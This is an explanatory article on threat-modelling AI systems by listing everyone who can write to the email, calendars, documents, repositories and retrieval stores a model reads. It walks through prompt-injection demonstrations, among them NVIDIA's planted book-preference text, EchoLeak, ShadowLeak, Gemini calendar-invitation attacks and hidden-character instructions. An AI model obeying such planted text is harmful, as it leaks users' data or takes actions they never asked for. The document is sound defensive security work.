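# Writer-population analysis: identifying everyone who can write to an AI system's data sources

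## What does it mean to ask who can write to an AI system's data?

Writer-population analysis is the step in planning an AI system's security that lists, for each source the model reads, everyone who can put text there. For example, an AI assistant that summarises a mailbox takes in text from anyone who knows the address. Most of that text comes from colleagues, customers, shops, mailing lists and strangers rather than the mailbox's owner. Any of them can include an instruction meant for the assistant, such as a line in white type asking it to forward last month's invoices to another address.

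An *input channel* is any source whose text reaches the model. A *writer* is a person, account or program that can cause text of its choosing to appear in a channel, and the *writer population* is the set of all writers. For the mailbox, the channel is the inbox and the writer population is roughly everyone with an internet connection. Identifying the writers takes a second for the mailbox and longer for a company wiki, and it can take days for a search index that a program fills overnight from a dozen other places.

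### How an application builds the model's input

A large language model takes one sequence of text and continues it. The application around the model builds that sequence for each call. It starts with instructions that the developer wrote (the system prompt), then adds the user's request, then any other material the task seems to need. That material may be passages from a *retrieval store*, an indexed collection that the application searches, or the results of tools such as a web browser or a calendar lookup.

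NVIDIA's early post *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* describes a toy application that answers questions about people's taste in books. When a user asks for Jim's favourite book, the application converts the question to a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searches its data store for passages with similar vectors. It finds a sentence recording that Jim's favourite is *The Hobbit*. It then combines the developer's instruction, the question and that sentence, with the word "CITATIONS" before the sentence, and sends the combined text to the model, which answers *The Hobbit*. The user sees only the question and the answer, but whoever added the sentence about Jim to the store has supplied part of the model's input.

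An agent is a system that lets a model choose its next action. The model requests a file, the application appends the file's contents to the model's input, and the model reads the longer input and requests something else. After twenty such steps, most of the input may be text that neither the developer nor the user has seen.

### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Applications usually put tags around each stretch of text to give it a role, such as system, user or tool, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Each role has a rank. System text outranks user text, and the model should use tool text as information but not follow instructions in it. Their experiments suggest that the model's internal state does not preserve this ranking. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads that internal state, on identical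 passages in different tags, so that it could learn only from the tags. When they then tested it on text that sounded like a user but carried the tool tag, the probe mostly classed it as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Older, related attacks such as SQL injection can be prevented. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and careless code runs them. Database queries have a grammar, so a programmer can fix the structure of the query first and insert the user's text afterwards, where the database never treats it as a command. Natural language has no such grammar, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, and training teaches models to follow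 instructions wherever they appear. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word).

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that maps instructions and data into one vector space without enforcing a separation between them. Even if the proof holds, it rules out only perfect prevention and doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Training can greatly reduce the success rate of a single attempt, but it helps much less against someone who keeps trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which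 newer models have since replaced. In coding environments, adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. These figures don't cover email, but a stranger who knows an email address can send it a hundred messages.

In an *indirect prompt injection*, someone plants instructions in content that an AI system reads while doing a task for someone else. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for*, at a time when most work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was a user typing into a chat window. They found that instructions on a web page could affect Bing Chat, which could then read whatever page was open in Microsoft's browser, even when the person viewing the page could not see them. David C gives a more everyday example, in which a recruiter asks a model to score CVs against a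 job's requirements and a candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate can do this without a login to the recruiter's system.

### Reading, starting and writing

The CV case shows the difference between three questions that people often confuse: who can read a source, who can start the AI system (its *invoker*), and who can write what the system reads. The answers differ in most useful systems, but in small, closed systems one person may fill every role, which may explain the confusion.

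| System | Who can read the source | Who can start the system | Who can write to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox summariser | The owner | The owner | Anyone who knows the address |
| CV screening | Recruiters | Recruiters | Every applicant |
| Browser assistant on a public page | Anyone | The person browsing | The site's owner, and anyone who can post there |
| Book-preference service | The application, for all its users | Any user | Anyone who can fill in the form |

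Words like "private" and "confidential" describe who can read data, not who can write to it. A mailbox is among the most private data sources, but it is also among the most open to writing. Checking the invoker's identity doesn't help much either. The recruiter logged in properly and made a legitimate request, but the system's input also included the candidate's hidden line.

The invoker's own message can contain text that someone else wrote. Greshake and colleagues describe an exploit in which a website adds a malicious prompt to text that a visitor copies and then pastes into ChatGPT along with a question. Narisetty and colleagues follow the usual convention of trusting the system prompt and the user's direct input, and distrusting everything else: documents, web pages, tool results, email, the output of other agents, and the system's own stored memory. But they add that the user's input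 can be wrongly labeled as trusted, because the user may have pasted it.

Even if everything beyond the prompt and the request is untrusted, one reason to list who can write it is to decide which tools an assistant should have. David C passes on a rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant that reads email from strangers should get only the tools its owner would give a stranger, while one that reads a channel where only the finance team can write could keep many more. A designer cannot apply this rule without knowing who the party is, and overlooking even one writer gives the assistant too many privileges. Distrusting all of the data avoids that mistake, but it takes tools away from assistants that could safely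 have kept them.

### Where the question comes from

Security engineers were asking a version of this question long before language models, as part of *threat modelling*, a structured way of working out what can go wrong in a system and what to do about it. The resulting document is called a *threat model*. W3C's draft *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026) defines it as a description of the system, the people with a stake in it, the threats, the assumptions and the responses.

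The work usually starts from a *data-flow diagram*, which shows the outside parties, the processes that handle data, the stores that keep it, and arrows for its movement. The diagram needs only enough detail to show the security properties, according to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*. The analyst draws *trust boundaries* across the arrows to mark where data passes between parties with different authority. If the diagram has no visible boundary, the W3C editors suggest checking whether everything in it really has the same privilege or something is missing.

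OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, a page on the archived wiki of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a classic description of the procedure. The analyst lists the *entry points*, the interfaces an attacker could use to interact with the application or supply it with data. For each entry point, the analyst also lists the *trust levels*, the access rights needed to use it. The page's example is a college library website with nine trust levels, from the anonymous visitor to the database account with read and write rights. Anonymous visitors can reach the login page, but only librarians and users with valid credentials can reach the search page.

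This comes close to a list of writers. The same page also covers STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, including *tampering*, the malicious alteration of stored data or data in transit. Yet someone who used both in good faith could still miss a writer. Suppose the college adds a chat assistant that reads catalogue entries and recommends books, and a librarian pastes a publisher's blurb into a new entry. This isn't tampering, because the librarian was allowed to add the book. On the old site, the blurb was just text for students to read, but now the publisher, who holds none of the nine trust levels, can use it to address the assistant.

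The first attempts to draw language-model applications this way, in 2023, caught part of the problem. That June, GTKlondike published a diagram in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications* through the AI Village, a community of security and machine-learning practitioners. It has four elements: external prompt sources, the model, server-side functions, and private data sources such as internal documents or a vector database. One trust boundary correctly separates the model from the external sources, which include email bodies and website content as well as users. Greshake and colleagues had described the attack only months earlier. Another boundary separates the model from the private data, where GTKlondike lists two vulnerabilities: prompt input can control the model's output, and users can retrieve sensitive information they have no right to. In both cases, GTKlondike treats the store as something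 to protect from the wrong readers, and doesn't list the possibility that the wrong person has written to it. The exercise was offered as a high-level starting point, so the omission is understandable.

NVIDIA's post addressed that gap. In the book service, an attacker uses the preferences form to tell the model to ignore all other evidence, because everyone's favourite book is *The Divine Comedy*. The application stores this text. When another user later asks what Sonia Young enjoys, the search retrieves the planted text along with Sonia's real entry, and the answer is *The Divine Comedy*. This is *stored* prompt injection, and it required no break-in because the form worked as designed. NVIDIA urged developers to consider the risk of letting "anyone who has ever had write access" to the sources communicate with the model. Its red team was still reporting this weakness in 2025.

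The word "ever" in that warning matters because text can remain after its writer's account is gone. A contractor who left two years ago still belongs to the writer population if the contractor's pages are still in the index. The post's main remedy, sanitising the input much as developers do against SQL injection, has aged less well. David C now warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. The post also suggested restricting who can contribute to the store, which does not depend on recognising an attack.

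Microsoft currently advises developers to treat all external inputs as untrusted and to isolate them from system instructions. This is sound advice, but it depends on the team knowing which inputs are external. The publisher's blurb is stored in the college's own database and looks as internal as anything else there. Shostack + Associates, a threat-modelling consultancy, say in their whitepaper on PHANTOM-B, a checklist of threats to language models, that data-flow diagrams need no extension to cover such systems. They are probably right about the symbols, but the library's diagram lacked a note beside the catalogue saying whose words end up in it.

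This work has no single established name. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) define an "external-content adversary" as someone who controls web pages, PDFs, emails, tickets or repositories that a system may later retrieve. They also list "RAG-corpus write access" among the capabilities an attacker may have. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the practice of fetching passages to add to a prompt. Other researchers speak of attacker-controlled sources, or of taint sources, a term from program analysis. Work on integrity labels, which record how far to trust the origin of a piece of data, starts from the same question and uses software to enforce the answer.

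A list of writers records only who can put text in front of the model. The publisher, the former contractor and the shop with a newsletter all go on it, though most of them will never plant anything. The list is therefore consistent with standard advice against modeling potential attackers. MDN's *Threat modeling*, a page in a widely used reference for web developers, gives this advice because portraits of attackers can bias the analysis.

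## How are the input channels and their writers listed?

Listing an AI system's writers takes five steps:

1. Trace the model's input back to every source that supplies text.
2. Split a source wherever its parts have different writers.
3. List each part's direct writers, meaning those who can place text there themselves.
4. Record what a writer needs, who must approve the text, and whether anyone can verify its author.
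5. Set a date for the next check, and name the changes that should bring it forward.

Lynch and Harang (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk from NVIDIA's AI red team at the Black Hat security conference, place this work within a wider analysis. They describe a "Universal Antipattern" in which untrusted input enters a system, something that an attacker can manipulate (such as a language model) processes it, and a tool acts on the result. For the three stages, they ask in turn what input an attacker can control, what is downstream and what its weaknesses are, and what the system invokes afterwards and where that runs.

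The list of writers identifies who could control what a system reads, and it varies a lot between systems. In one demonstration, an attacker emails an employee a message containing instructions for Microsoft Copilot. When the employee later asks where to find payroll information, Copilot tells them to log in again through a link to the attacker's site, which collects the password. Another demonstration targets PandasAI, a library that answers questions about tables of data by writing and running Python. A malicious request makes it run the attacker's code on the host machine. Anyone who knows the employee's address could try the email attack, but only someone who can send PandasAI a request could try the second, so the list of writers there is the list of users.

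A team can mostly look up who can write to each input channel, even before the system is running. To answer the other two questions, it has to study the model and its tools, and probably test them.

### Tracing the input to its sources

The best starting point is the full text that the application sent to the model during a real task. The analyst marks each passage with the code that added it and where that code found it. For example, a paragraph about holiday allowances might come from the retrieval store, a list of file names from the shared drive, and a note that the user prefers short answers from the assistant's memory.

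Observing one task reveals only one route through the system. Lynch and Harang sort agents by how predictable the route is. If an application makes a fixed chain of calls, its developers know the whole data flow in advance. If it can branch but not loop, they can still trace every possible route, although the user's request and the tools' results determine which one it takes. If it can loop, the number of possible routes grows exponentially.

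The analyst needs to list only the sources, not every order in which an agent might use them. An agent with a calendar tool and a ticket tool can alternate between them in countless ways, but it still reads only a calendar and a ticket queue. So the analyst should also list everything that each of the agent's tools can return, including tools that the recorded task didn't use. This works less well for general-purpose tools such as a command line or a web browser, which can fetch almost anything. For an agent that browses the web, Lynch and Harang's answer to where untrusted input could enter is "Basically anywhere on the internet!"

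Their diagram of inputs, which they label incomplete, has nine entries: retrieved data, web data, the user's input, tool descriptions, tool outputs, conversation history, memory kept between sessions, delegation between agents, and the model's working notes. It also lists history, memory and delegation as outputs. A model can save a sentence to memory and read it back later, so memory is an input even if no outsider has access to it.

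Tool descriptions are easy to miss because they look like part of the program. The company that supplies a tool usually also writes the description of what the tool does and when the model should use it. If the application fetches this description from the supplier each time it starts, the supplier can change it at any time and is therefore a writer.

The short pieces of text around the main content are also easy to miss. An assistant that searches a shared drive may read a list of file names before it opens anything, so a guest can put an instruction in a file's name and reach the assistant even if it never opens the file. Anyone who can create a branch in a repository that a coding assistant reads can do the same with the branch's name. Web servers commonly log the name a visitor's browser reports, which the visitor can set to anything. An assistant that summarises error logs may therefore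 be reading text from strangers, even though only engineers can open the logs. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* tells developers to sanitise file names, document titles and other external strings, although the risk it addresses there is that a command line might run them.

*LLM Attack Vector Checklist for Threat Modeling* (Mr-Akuma, 2026) has a much longer list, which includes image descriptions, search snippets, tool error messages, tracked changes, speaker notes and text that software extracts from scanned images. Its author is pseudonymous, and each entry has a question rather than an incident, so the checklist works better as a memory aid than as evidence of what attackers do.

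### Splitting a source where its writers differ

A shared document may count as two sources. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores permissions for Google Drive, Calendar, YouTube and hundreds of other Google services. In one of the paper's examples, everyone who can edit a document can also comment on it, but some people can only comment. If an assistant reads both the text and the comments, the comments are a separate channel with more writers.

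A data source counts as more than one channel if anyone can write to one part of it but not another. A code repository usually does, because only a few people can change the code while a much larger group can report a problem. A drive does if only the HR team can edit the HR folder. Applying this test to every file in a large company could produce thousands of rows. The analyst can safely merge parts by treating the merged channel as open to everyone who can write to any of them, which overcounts the writers but omits nobody. Describing a whole drive by its best-protected folder is also quick, but it omits people who can write only to the other folders.

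Giving parts of a channel their own rows is useful only if the application keeps those parts separate. If the code that fetches a document joins its text and comments into one string, later steps in the system cannot distinguish the commenters' words from the rest. Until the code changes, the document should have one row that includes commenters among its writers.

### Listing the direct writers

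For each channel, the analyst needs the permissions actually in force, which can differ from what the sharing screen shows. For example, a folder might be shared with a group called Product. That group may contain a second group for contractors, and the contractors' agency may decide who belongs to it. The sharing screen would then show only Product, even though people whom nobody at the company has met can write to the folder.

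Staff are usually the easiest writers to list. Guests have accounts but work for someone else, and their access can outlast the project they joined for. If a document has a link that lets anyone edit it, there is no list of names, and the link can be forwarded, so the accurate entry is "anyone who obtains the link". Service accounts, which belong to programs, need one entry for the program and another for the people who control it or hold its password. Suppliers may write through their own service accounts, tool descriptions or monthly files. Public forms and email addresses accept text from people without an account.

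Administrators can give themselves access to nearly everything, so they count as writers of nearly every channel. Listing them in every row would repeat the same dozen names, so it is reasonable to list them once for each platform. The exception is a channel with very few other writers, such as a folder that only two finance managers can edit, because administrators make up most of its writer population.

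### What permission-analysis tools can answer

A large company has too many nested groups and overlapping policies to work through by hand. Several tools do this automatically, and they are good at identifying who can modify a given resource within one platform.

On Amazon Web Services (AWS), policies attached to the user, the data and the whole organisation together determine who can use a stored file or database. According to AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work*, IAM Access Analyzer translates policies into logical statements and runs them through solvers, programs that work out which combinations of conditions can be true. It identifies external access without looking at logs, so its findings include outsiders who could get access but never have. This suits a list of writers, because someone who has never written to a channel could still do so.

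The analyser has separate modes for external and internal access. The external mode reports access from outside a "zone of trust", an AWS account or organisation that the customer chooses. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, it treats sharing inside that zone as safe and produces no finding. If a team uses only this mode and gets no findings, it knows that no outsider appears to have access, but it doesn't know which of the company's own accounts can write to the data. In June 2025, AWS introduced the internal mode, which lists the users and roles in an organisation that can access selected storage buckets and databases (AWS, 2025).

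"Access" also includes reading, so the analyst has to pick out the write permissions. AWS's *Reviewing bucket access using IAM Access Analyzer for S3* explains that a finding about external access to a storage bucket can show whether the access is read or write and which policy or access control list grants it.

According to AWS, the tool can't identify who is in an outside account that has access, and it produces no internal findings for an organisation with more than 70,000 users and roles. It also doesn't report access by AWS's own services or internal service accounts. This may be the most important gap for an AI system, because a program often fills the store that the model reads. When the tool can't determine whether a policy gives an outsider access, it reports that the outsider has access, which is the right way to err when listing writers.

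Analysts can use Google Cloud's Policy Analyzer to answer similar questions and to find out who can impersonate a service account. It ignores policies that deny access, so it may list someone who can't write. It also ignores access control lists on storage buckets, so it omits anyone whose only write access comes from such a list. It can replace a group with its members, but only up to 1,000 per group, and it expands groups within groups only if the analyst has permission to see them. Because of these limits on groups alone, an analyst who treats the output as complete could miss the contractors in the Product group.

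Zanzibar shows why the wording of a query matters. It stores each permission as a statement that a user, or a set of users, has some relation to an object. Suppose it held these invented statements:

- Anne is an editor of the roadmap.
- The roadmap is in the Plans folder.
- Members of Product are editors of the Plans folder.
- Members of Contractors are members of Product.

In the notation of Pang and colleagues, the statement that Anne is an editor of the roadmap would be `doc:roadmap#editor@anne`. If contractors can edit the roadmap's folder, and a rule lets a folder's editors edit every document in it, then every contractor can edit the roadmap, although no single statement mentions both. The paper describes three requests that would give different results in this case. Read returns only the stored statements, so a request for the roadmap's editors would return only Anne. Check tests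 one named user, so it can confirm that a particular contractor has access but can't reveal one the analyst hasn't thought of. Expand is the only one suitable for finding unknown writers, because it follows the inheritance rules and returns a tree of users and groups, and the analyst can then expand those groups in turn.

Zanzibar is internal to Google, but OpenFGA is an open-source tool in the same style. OpenFGA's *Perform a List Users call* warns that public access comes back as a wildcard, a single entry that stands for every user, instead of a list of names. A script that counts names would therefore find almost no writers for a public document. In an example on the same page, Will belongs to the engineering group, which can view a document, but the result doesn't include him because the query asked for groups instead of users.

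Attackers and defenders use the tool BloodHound to find chains of control. It represents accounts, groups and resources as points in a graph and connects two points when one gives control over the other. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for GitHub in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) describes its extension to the code-hosting service GitHub and gives "Who can actually influence a critical branch?" as one of the questions it should answer. Reviewing settings one at a time can't answer this, because nested teams, custom roles and exceptions combine in ways that nobody intended.

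The graph also helps find people who have no access yet but could give it to themselves. In Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts, anyone with general write access to a group can add themselves to it, as SpecterOps documents. According to SpecterOps' *Owns*, the owner of an object can change its permissions whatever its access list contains. People can also gain access through stolen credentials. SpecterOps recounts an intrusion from a Google Cloud report in which attackers with access to a GitHub account extracted a service account's token and used that service account to reach the victim's production systems. The list should therefore include anyone who can reach a service account's token, along with the program that normally uses it.

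Yet the GitHub extension can't represent one of the easiest ways to write to a repository, which is to post an *issue* (a report or request) or a comment. SpecterOps lists more than forty kinds of object in the extension, including branches, secrets and workflows, but not issues or comments. The extension records which roles can close, reopen or delete an issue, but not who can open one. This makes sense for its purpose, because anyone with a GitHub account can normally open an issue on a public repository, and doing so gives no control over the code. The omission becomes a problem only when an AI system reads the issues.

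All these tools analyse permissions, so they miss some of the largest writer populations, such as strangers who can send an email or publish a web page without needing permission. The tools are therefore most useful for channels that are supposed to be closed, where they can find writers the team didn't expect. For open channels, the analyst already knows that anyone can write and only has to record it.

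### Recording conditions, approval and authorship

The record should state the least that someone needs to become a writer, because an attacker will look for the easiest way in. A list of names doesn't show this. An email address is easy to find, an account on a public site takes a minute to open, and a guest invitation must come from someone inside the company.

Requiring approval reduces the number of people who can get text into a channel on their own, but only if nobody can skip the approval. SpecterOps' *Computed Branch Access Edges* describes two gates that a GitHub branch can have. One requires a review before a change enters the branch, and the other restricts who may push changes to it. Someone who wants to push directly has to get through both. Administrators can skip the review unless the team has turned on a setting that applies the rules to them too, but they can always bypass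 the push restriction, even with that setting on. Individual people and teams may also have exceptions. An entry that says "requires review" is therefore incomplete unless it also names everyone who can skip the review.

The same calculation can miss some writers. If a review rule blocks a developer from pushing directly, BloodHound doesn't mark that developer as able to write to the branch. But the developer can still propose a change, and the text will enter the branch once a colleague accepts it. A complete list includes both the people who can write alone and those who need an approver.

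Approvers can also miss text that the model reads. Lynch and Harang made an instruction file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, that appeared to contain only the sentence "Please only write secure code". They had inserted further instructions between two of the words, using invisible characters that the model could read. A colleague reviewing the file on an ordinary screen would have had no reason to reject it. The approver column should therefore describe what the approver sees if this differs from what the model receives.

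What a system records about authorship can similarly fall short of what the analyst wants to know. A shared drive can show which account added a paragraph, but not whether the account's owner wrote it or pasted it from a website. In Git, the system that most developers use to track changes to code, anyone can enter any name as the author, although the hosting service records which account pushed the change. An email's sender line is also easy to forge unless there are further checks. It helps to record whether the system verifies a person, an account, a domain or nothing. A design that gives more trust to documents from finance staff depends on this entry, because a name that anyone can type is not evidence of who wrote the document.

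### Deciding when to repeat the check

Permissions change often, and some tools take longer than others to show the changes. AWS may take up to 30 minutes to update an external finding after someone changes a resource's policy. After a change to a policy that limits access to resources across the organisation, the update may not appear until the next periodic scan, within 24 hours. Google Cloud's analyser shows almost all changes within minutes but doesn't guarantee that its data is current. Zanzibar has a Watch request that returns every change in order. A company with a tool like this can compare the current writers with its list every day and alert someone when a new group appears.

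But no permission tool will detect a new channel. If a developer connects an assistant to the company's customer reviews, all the permissions stay the same, but the assistant now reads text from the public. The most important events to catch are therefore changes to the assistant itself, such as a new tool, a new data source or a new kind of memory. The simplest way to catch them is to refuse any code change that adds a source unless it also adds a row to the list. Other relevant events include a repository becoming public, a change to the default sharing setting, and a supplier replacing its software.

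A fixed date is still necessary because some changes have no obvious event. Guests accumulate one at a time, and a group created for six people may have ninety a year later. The copy that the model reads may also be older than the permissions. Mr-Akuma's checklist includes the question of whether a document's permissions can change without an update to the index. When that happens, a list of current writers doesn't match the indexed text. Such a list also misses the former contractor whose pages are still in the index. To include such people, the analyst can record the date of the oldest text in the channel and check who has been able to write since then. If nobody kept that history, the record should list the earlier writers as unknown.

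### An invented example

Suppose a company has 400 staff, all of whom can use its AI assistant. The assistant reads mailboxes, a shared drive, support tickets, a code repository, web search results and its own memory. The repository is public, and 60 people from partner firms have guest access to the drive.

These six sources have seven channels. The repository needs two rows because 30 people can commit code to its default branch, the main version, while anyone with an account on the hosting site can open an issue. The drive needs only one because all 460 people can edit every folder the assistant reads. The analyst checked the branch and found that nobody can skip its review rule.

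| Channel | Direct writers | What a writer needs | Approver | What the system verifies about the author | Check early if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes | Anyone | An employee's address | None | At most the sending domain | The company adds a shared address |
| Shared drive | 400 staff and 60 guests | A staff account or a guest invitation | None | The account that saved the text | Guest or link settings change |
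| Support tickets | 25 agents | A helpdesk account | None | The agent's account | The helpdesk gains an integration |
| Default code branch | 30 committers | Write access to the repository | A second committer | The account that pushed the change | Review rules or exceptions change |
| Repository issues | Any account on the hosting site | A free account | None | The account, but not the person | The hosting site or its settings change |
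| Web search | Anyone | A page that the search engine includes | None | At most the site's domain | The search provider changes |
| Assistant's memory | No person directly | Not applicable | None | Nothing | The rules for saving memories change |

The company repeats the whole check every quarter. The table leaves out the assistant's own instructions, its tool descriptions and the user's request. A full record would have a row for each of these.

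Anyone can write to three of the seven channels: mailboxes, repository issues and web search. Issues count as open because anyone can get a free account on the hosting site. The drive, the tickets and the code have a limited number of direct writers. The total is 515, or 460 if all the agents and committers are staff, because the 25 agents and 30 committers would then already be counted among the 400.

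Two rows look safer than they are because they leave out indirect writers. The ticket row has only 25 names because it omits customers, whose emails the helpdesk software copies into tickets. The memory row says "No person directly" because nobody can open the memory and type into it, but the assistant decides what to save after reading the other six channels and talking to its users. NVIDIA's red team could in some cases change an agent's memory and instruction files by asking the agent to edit them. It also found that any authorised user on the internal network could reach several agents that held individual users' credentials.

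Combining the rows into one rating for the assistant would be a mistake, because the rating would be "anyone" even if the company removed all 60 guests from the drive. Separate rows are more informative for a particular task. If the assistant starts without any saved memories and reads only the drive and the code, 460 people could have placed text in front of it directly. If it also opens an inbox during that task, the number of people who could have done so is unlimited.

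## Who can write to email, calendars, documents and business records?

Strangers can put text into most of the sources an office assistant reads, usually through a feature working as intended. The table shows the minimum that someone with no company account and no inside help would need to do this.

| Channel | What a stranger needs | What may still keep the text out |
|---|---|---|
| Email | An employee's address | A spam filter |
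| Calendar | An employee's address | A setting that limits whose invitations appear |
| Shared documents | An employee's address, to share a file with | A company rule against files from outside |
| Customer records | A public web form | Checks on what the form accepts |
| Job applications | An open vacancy | Checks for hidden text |

### Why retrieval stores often have too many writers

NVIDIA's AI red team published its three most significant findings from assessing dozens of AI applications in October 2025. One was that applications ran model-written code without isolating it properly. Another was that they displayed links and images from a model's output, which can carry data to an attacker's server. The third was poor access control on retrieval stores.

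The first part concerned readers, who could sometimes retrieve documents they had no right to see. In some cases the permissions were already wrong in the original system. In others, the application had copied the documents using an account with too much read access, or permission changes were slow to reach the store.

The second part was broad write access, which the team says it commonly sees, but gives no count. The team's example is an application that retrieves passages from a user's mailbox, which strangers can write to. An attacker can plant text there that applies to only one narrow subject, which makes the text very hard to detect. Planting it is often the first step in a longer attack, which may end in wrong answers on that subject or the theft of the user's documents.

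Strangers' ability to send email and mistakes in the assistant's read permissions make each other worse. A stranger can put an instruction in an email that makes use of anything the assistant can read, including data it was given access to by mistake.

Closing the channel is difficult because the application is often useful only with open access. An assistant can't summarise a day's email without reading messages from outsiders. The team therefore suggests letting users exclude external email or search it as a separate source. An employee asking about holiday allowances would then get an answer based only on internal messages, while one asking what a supplier wrote yesterday would choose to search external mail. Outsiders could still write to the external source, but the assistant wouldn't read their messages for tasks that don't need them.

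If an application has to mix the two, the team recommends other defences, such as limiting which sites a browser can load images from or checking that retrieved text is relevant to the question.

### Email

Researchers have shown several times that an outsider's email can steer Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches an employee's email, files and chats. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. If the user clicked the link, the attacker received the data. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

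In Lynch and Harang's payroll demonstration, the attacker also needed only an employee's email address, and Copilot had access to the user's email and documents. According to *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits* (Witts, 2025), Microsoft responded by removing external web addresses from Copilot's answers. This limited what Copilot could send out, but outsiders could still write to the mailbox.

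Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs later found a way around that protection and called the flaw EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that an attacker only had to send the victim an email, from any address. Only employees could use Copilot, but it could retrieve material from the victim's mailbox, OneDrive, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. The email led Copilot to put confidential data into the web address of an image. The victim's browser then requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker.

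"Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to open the email or click a link, though they did have to use Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes that the employee at least occasionally asks Copilot to summarise email or find information. The attacker can't choose the question, so Aim Labs wrote a long email covering several common workplace subjects, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it. A relevance check on retrieved text might well have let this email through. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions missed it because the email read like a request to the human recipient.

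Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything. The flaw became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit, which is true of the product but could mislead, because the exploit was a proof of concept by researchers. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

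Ravia also writes that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to stop Copilot using external communications in some contexts. Of the changes described here, only this one reduces the number of people who can write to Copilot's input. It is similar to NVIDIA's separate source for external email and has the same drawback, that Copilot may ignore something the user needs.

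The problem extends beyond Microsoft. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An attacker who could email the user could make the agent search the inbox and send what it found to a website. The request came from the service's servers, so the user's browser and the monitoring on their company's computers might have shown nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. This too was a demonstration, with no evidence of a campaign against real users.

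### Calendars

Someone who sends a calendar invitation can write text, including the title, into the recipient's calendar. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant by putting instructions in invitation titles. Gemini read these titles when a user asked about upcoming events.

The attacker needed the user's email address and a calendar that would show the invitation. Google Calendar can be set to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds by email. The last setting makes the user an approver, but someone who accepts a meeting may not check its title for instructions to an assistant.

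The known-senders setting keeps out most strangers but not a boss, a former partner or anyone else who has been in touch before. Nassi and colleagues point out that such people may have the strongest motives, for example to find out where the user is. They also think most people keep the default setting, partly because Google warns that the known-senders setting may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts. This is plausible, but the paper has no data on which settings people use.

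Changing the calendar setting doesn't protect the inbox either. The researchers put instructions in an email's subject line for two of their attacks, one that started a Zoom video call and one that stole an email's subject line.

The researchers got Gemini to delete calendar events and, in a connected home, to turn on a boiler and open a window. On Android phones, it could also open web pages and join a video call. Google had designed Gemini so that the part that reads the calendar couldn't start the part that controls the home. However, the calendar part passed its output, including the planted instruction, to a central model that could start either. An analyst who looked only at the calendar tool's permissions would have seriously underestimated what someone could do with an invitation.

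The researchers reported their findings on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Before publication, Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect planted instructions. Google's description of the techniques as "theoretical" understates them, since the researchers ran the attacks against the live product and sent Google videos. But they used only their own accounts, and they relied on someone else's earlier demonstration for disinformation, one of the paper's 14 scenarios.

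### Shared documents

An assistant that searches a person's documents may also search files that other people have shared with that person. If the company accepts files from outside, a stranger can write to this data source by creating a document and sharing it with an employee, even without permission to edit any of the company's files.

The drive row in the invented company's table lists 460 people who can edit the company's folders. If the assistant also searches files that outsiders have shared with its user, those files need a separate row, and almost anyone could write to them.

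For documents, NVIDIA's red team suggests letting users choose whether an assistant draws on their own files, files from people in their organisation, or everything. Such a filter has to check who can edit a file as well as who owns it, or a colleague's document that dozens of guests can edit will count as internal. The team also suggests keeping an authoritative set of documents for subjects such as HR and tightly controlling who can change it. If an assistant answered HR questions from that set alone, few people could write directly to its source, and its users would probably lose little.

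There is less evidence of attacks through shared documents than through email. Nassi and colleagues include shared Google Docs among their three sources of planted instructions. But their summary table lists a Google Doc for several demonstrations that the main text describes as using calendar invitations, so it isn't clear how many used a document.

### Web forms and customer records

Customers and prospective customers often supply the text in a company's customer records. Some of it arrives through other systems, as when helpdesk software turns an email into a ticket. People can also enter text more directly through a form on a public website.

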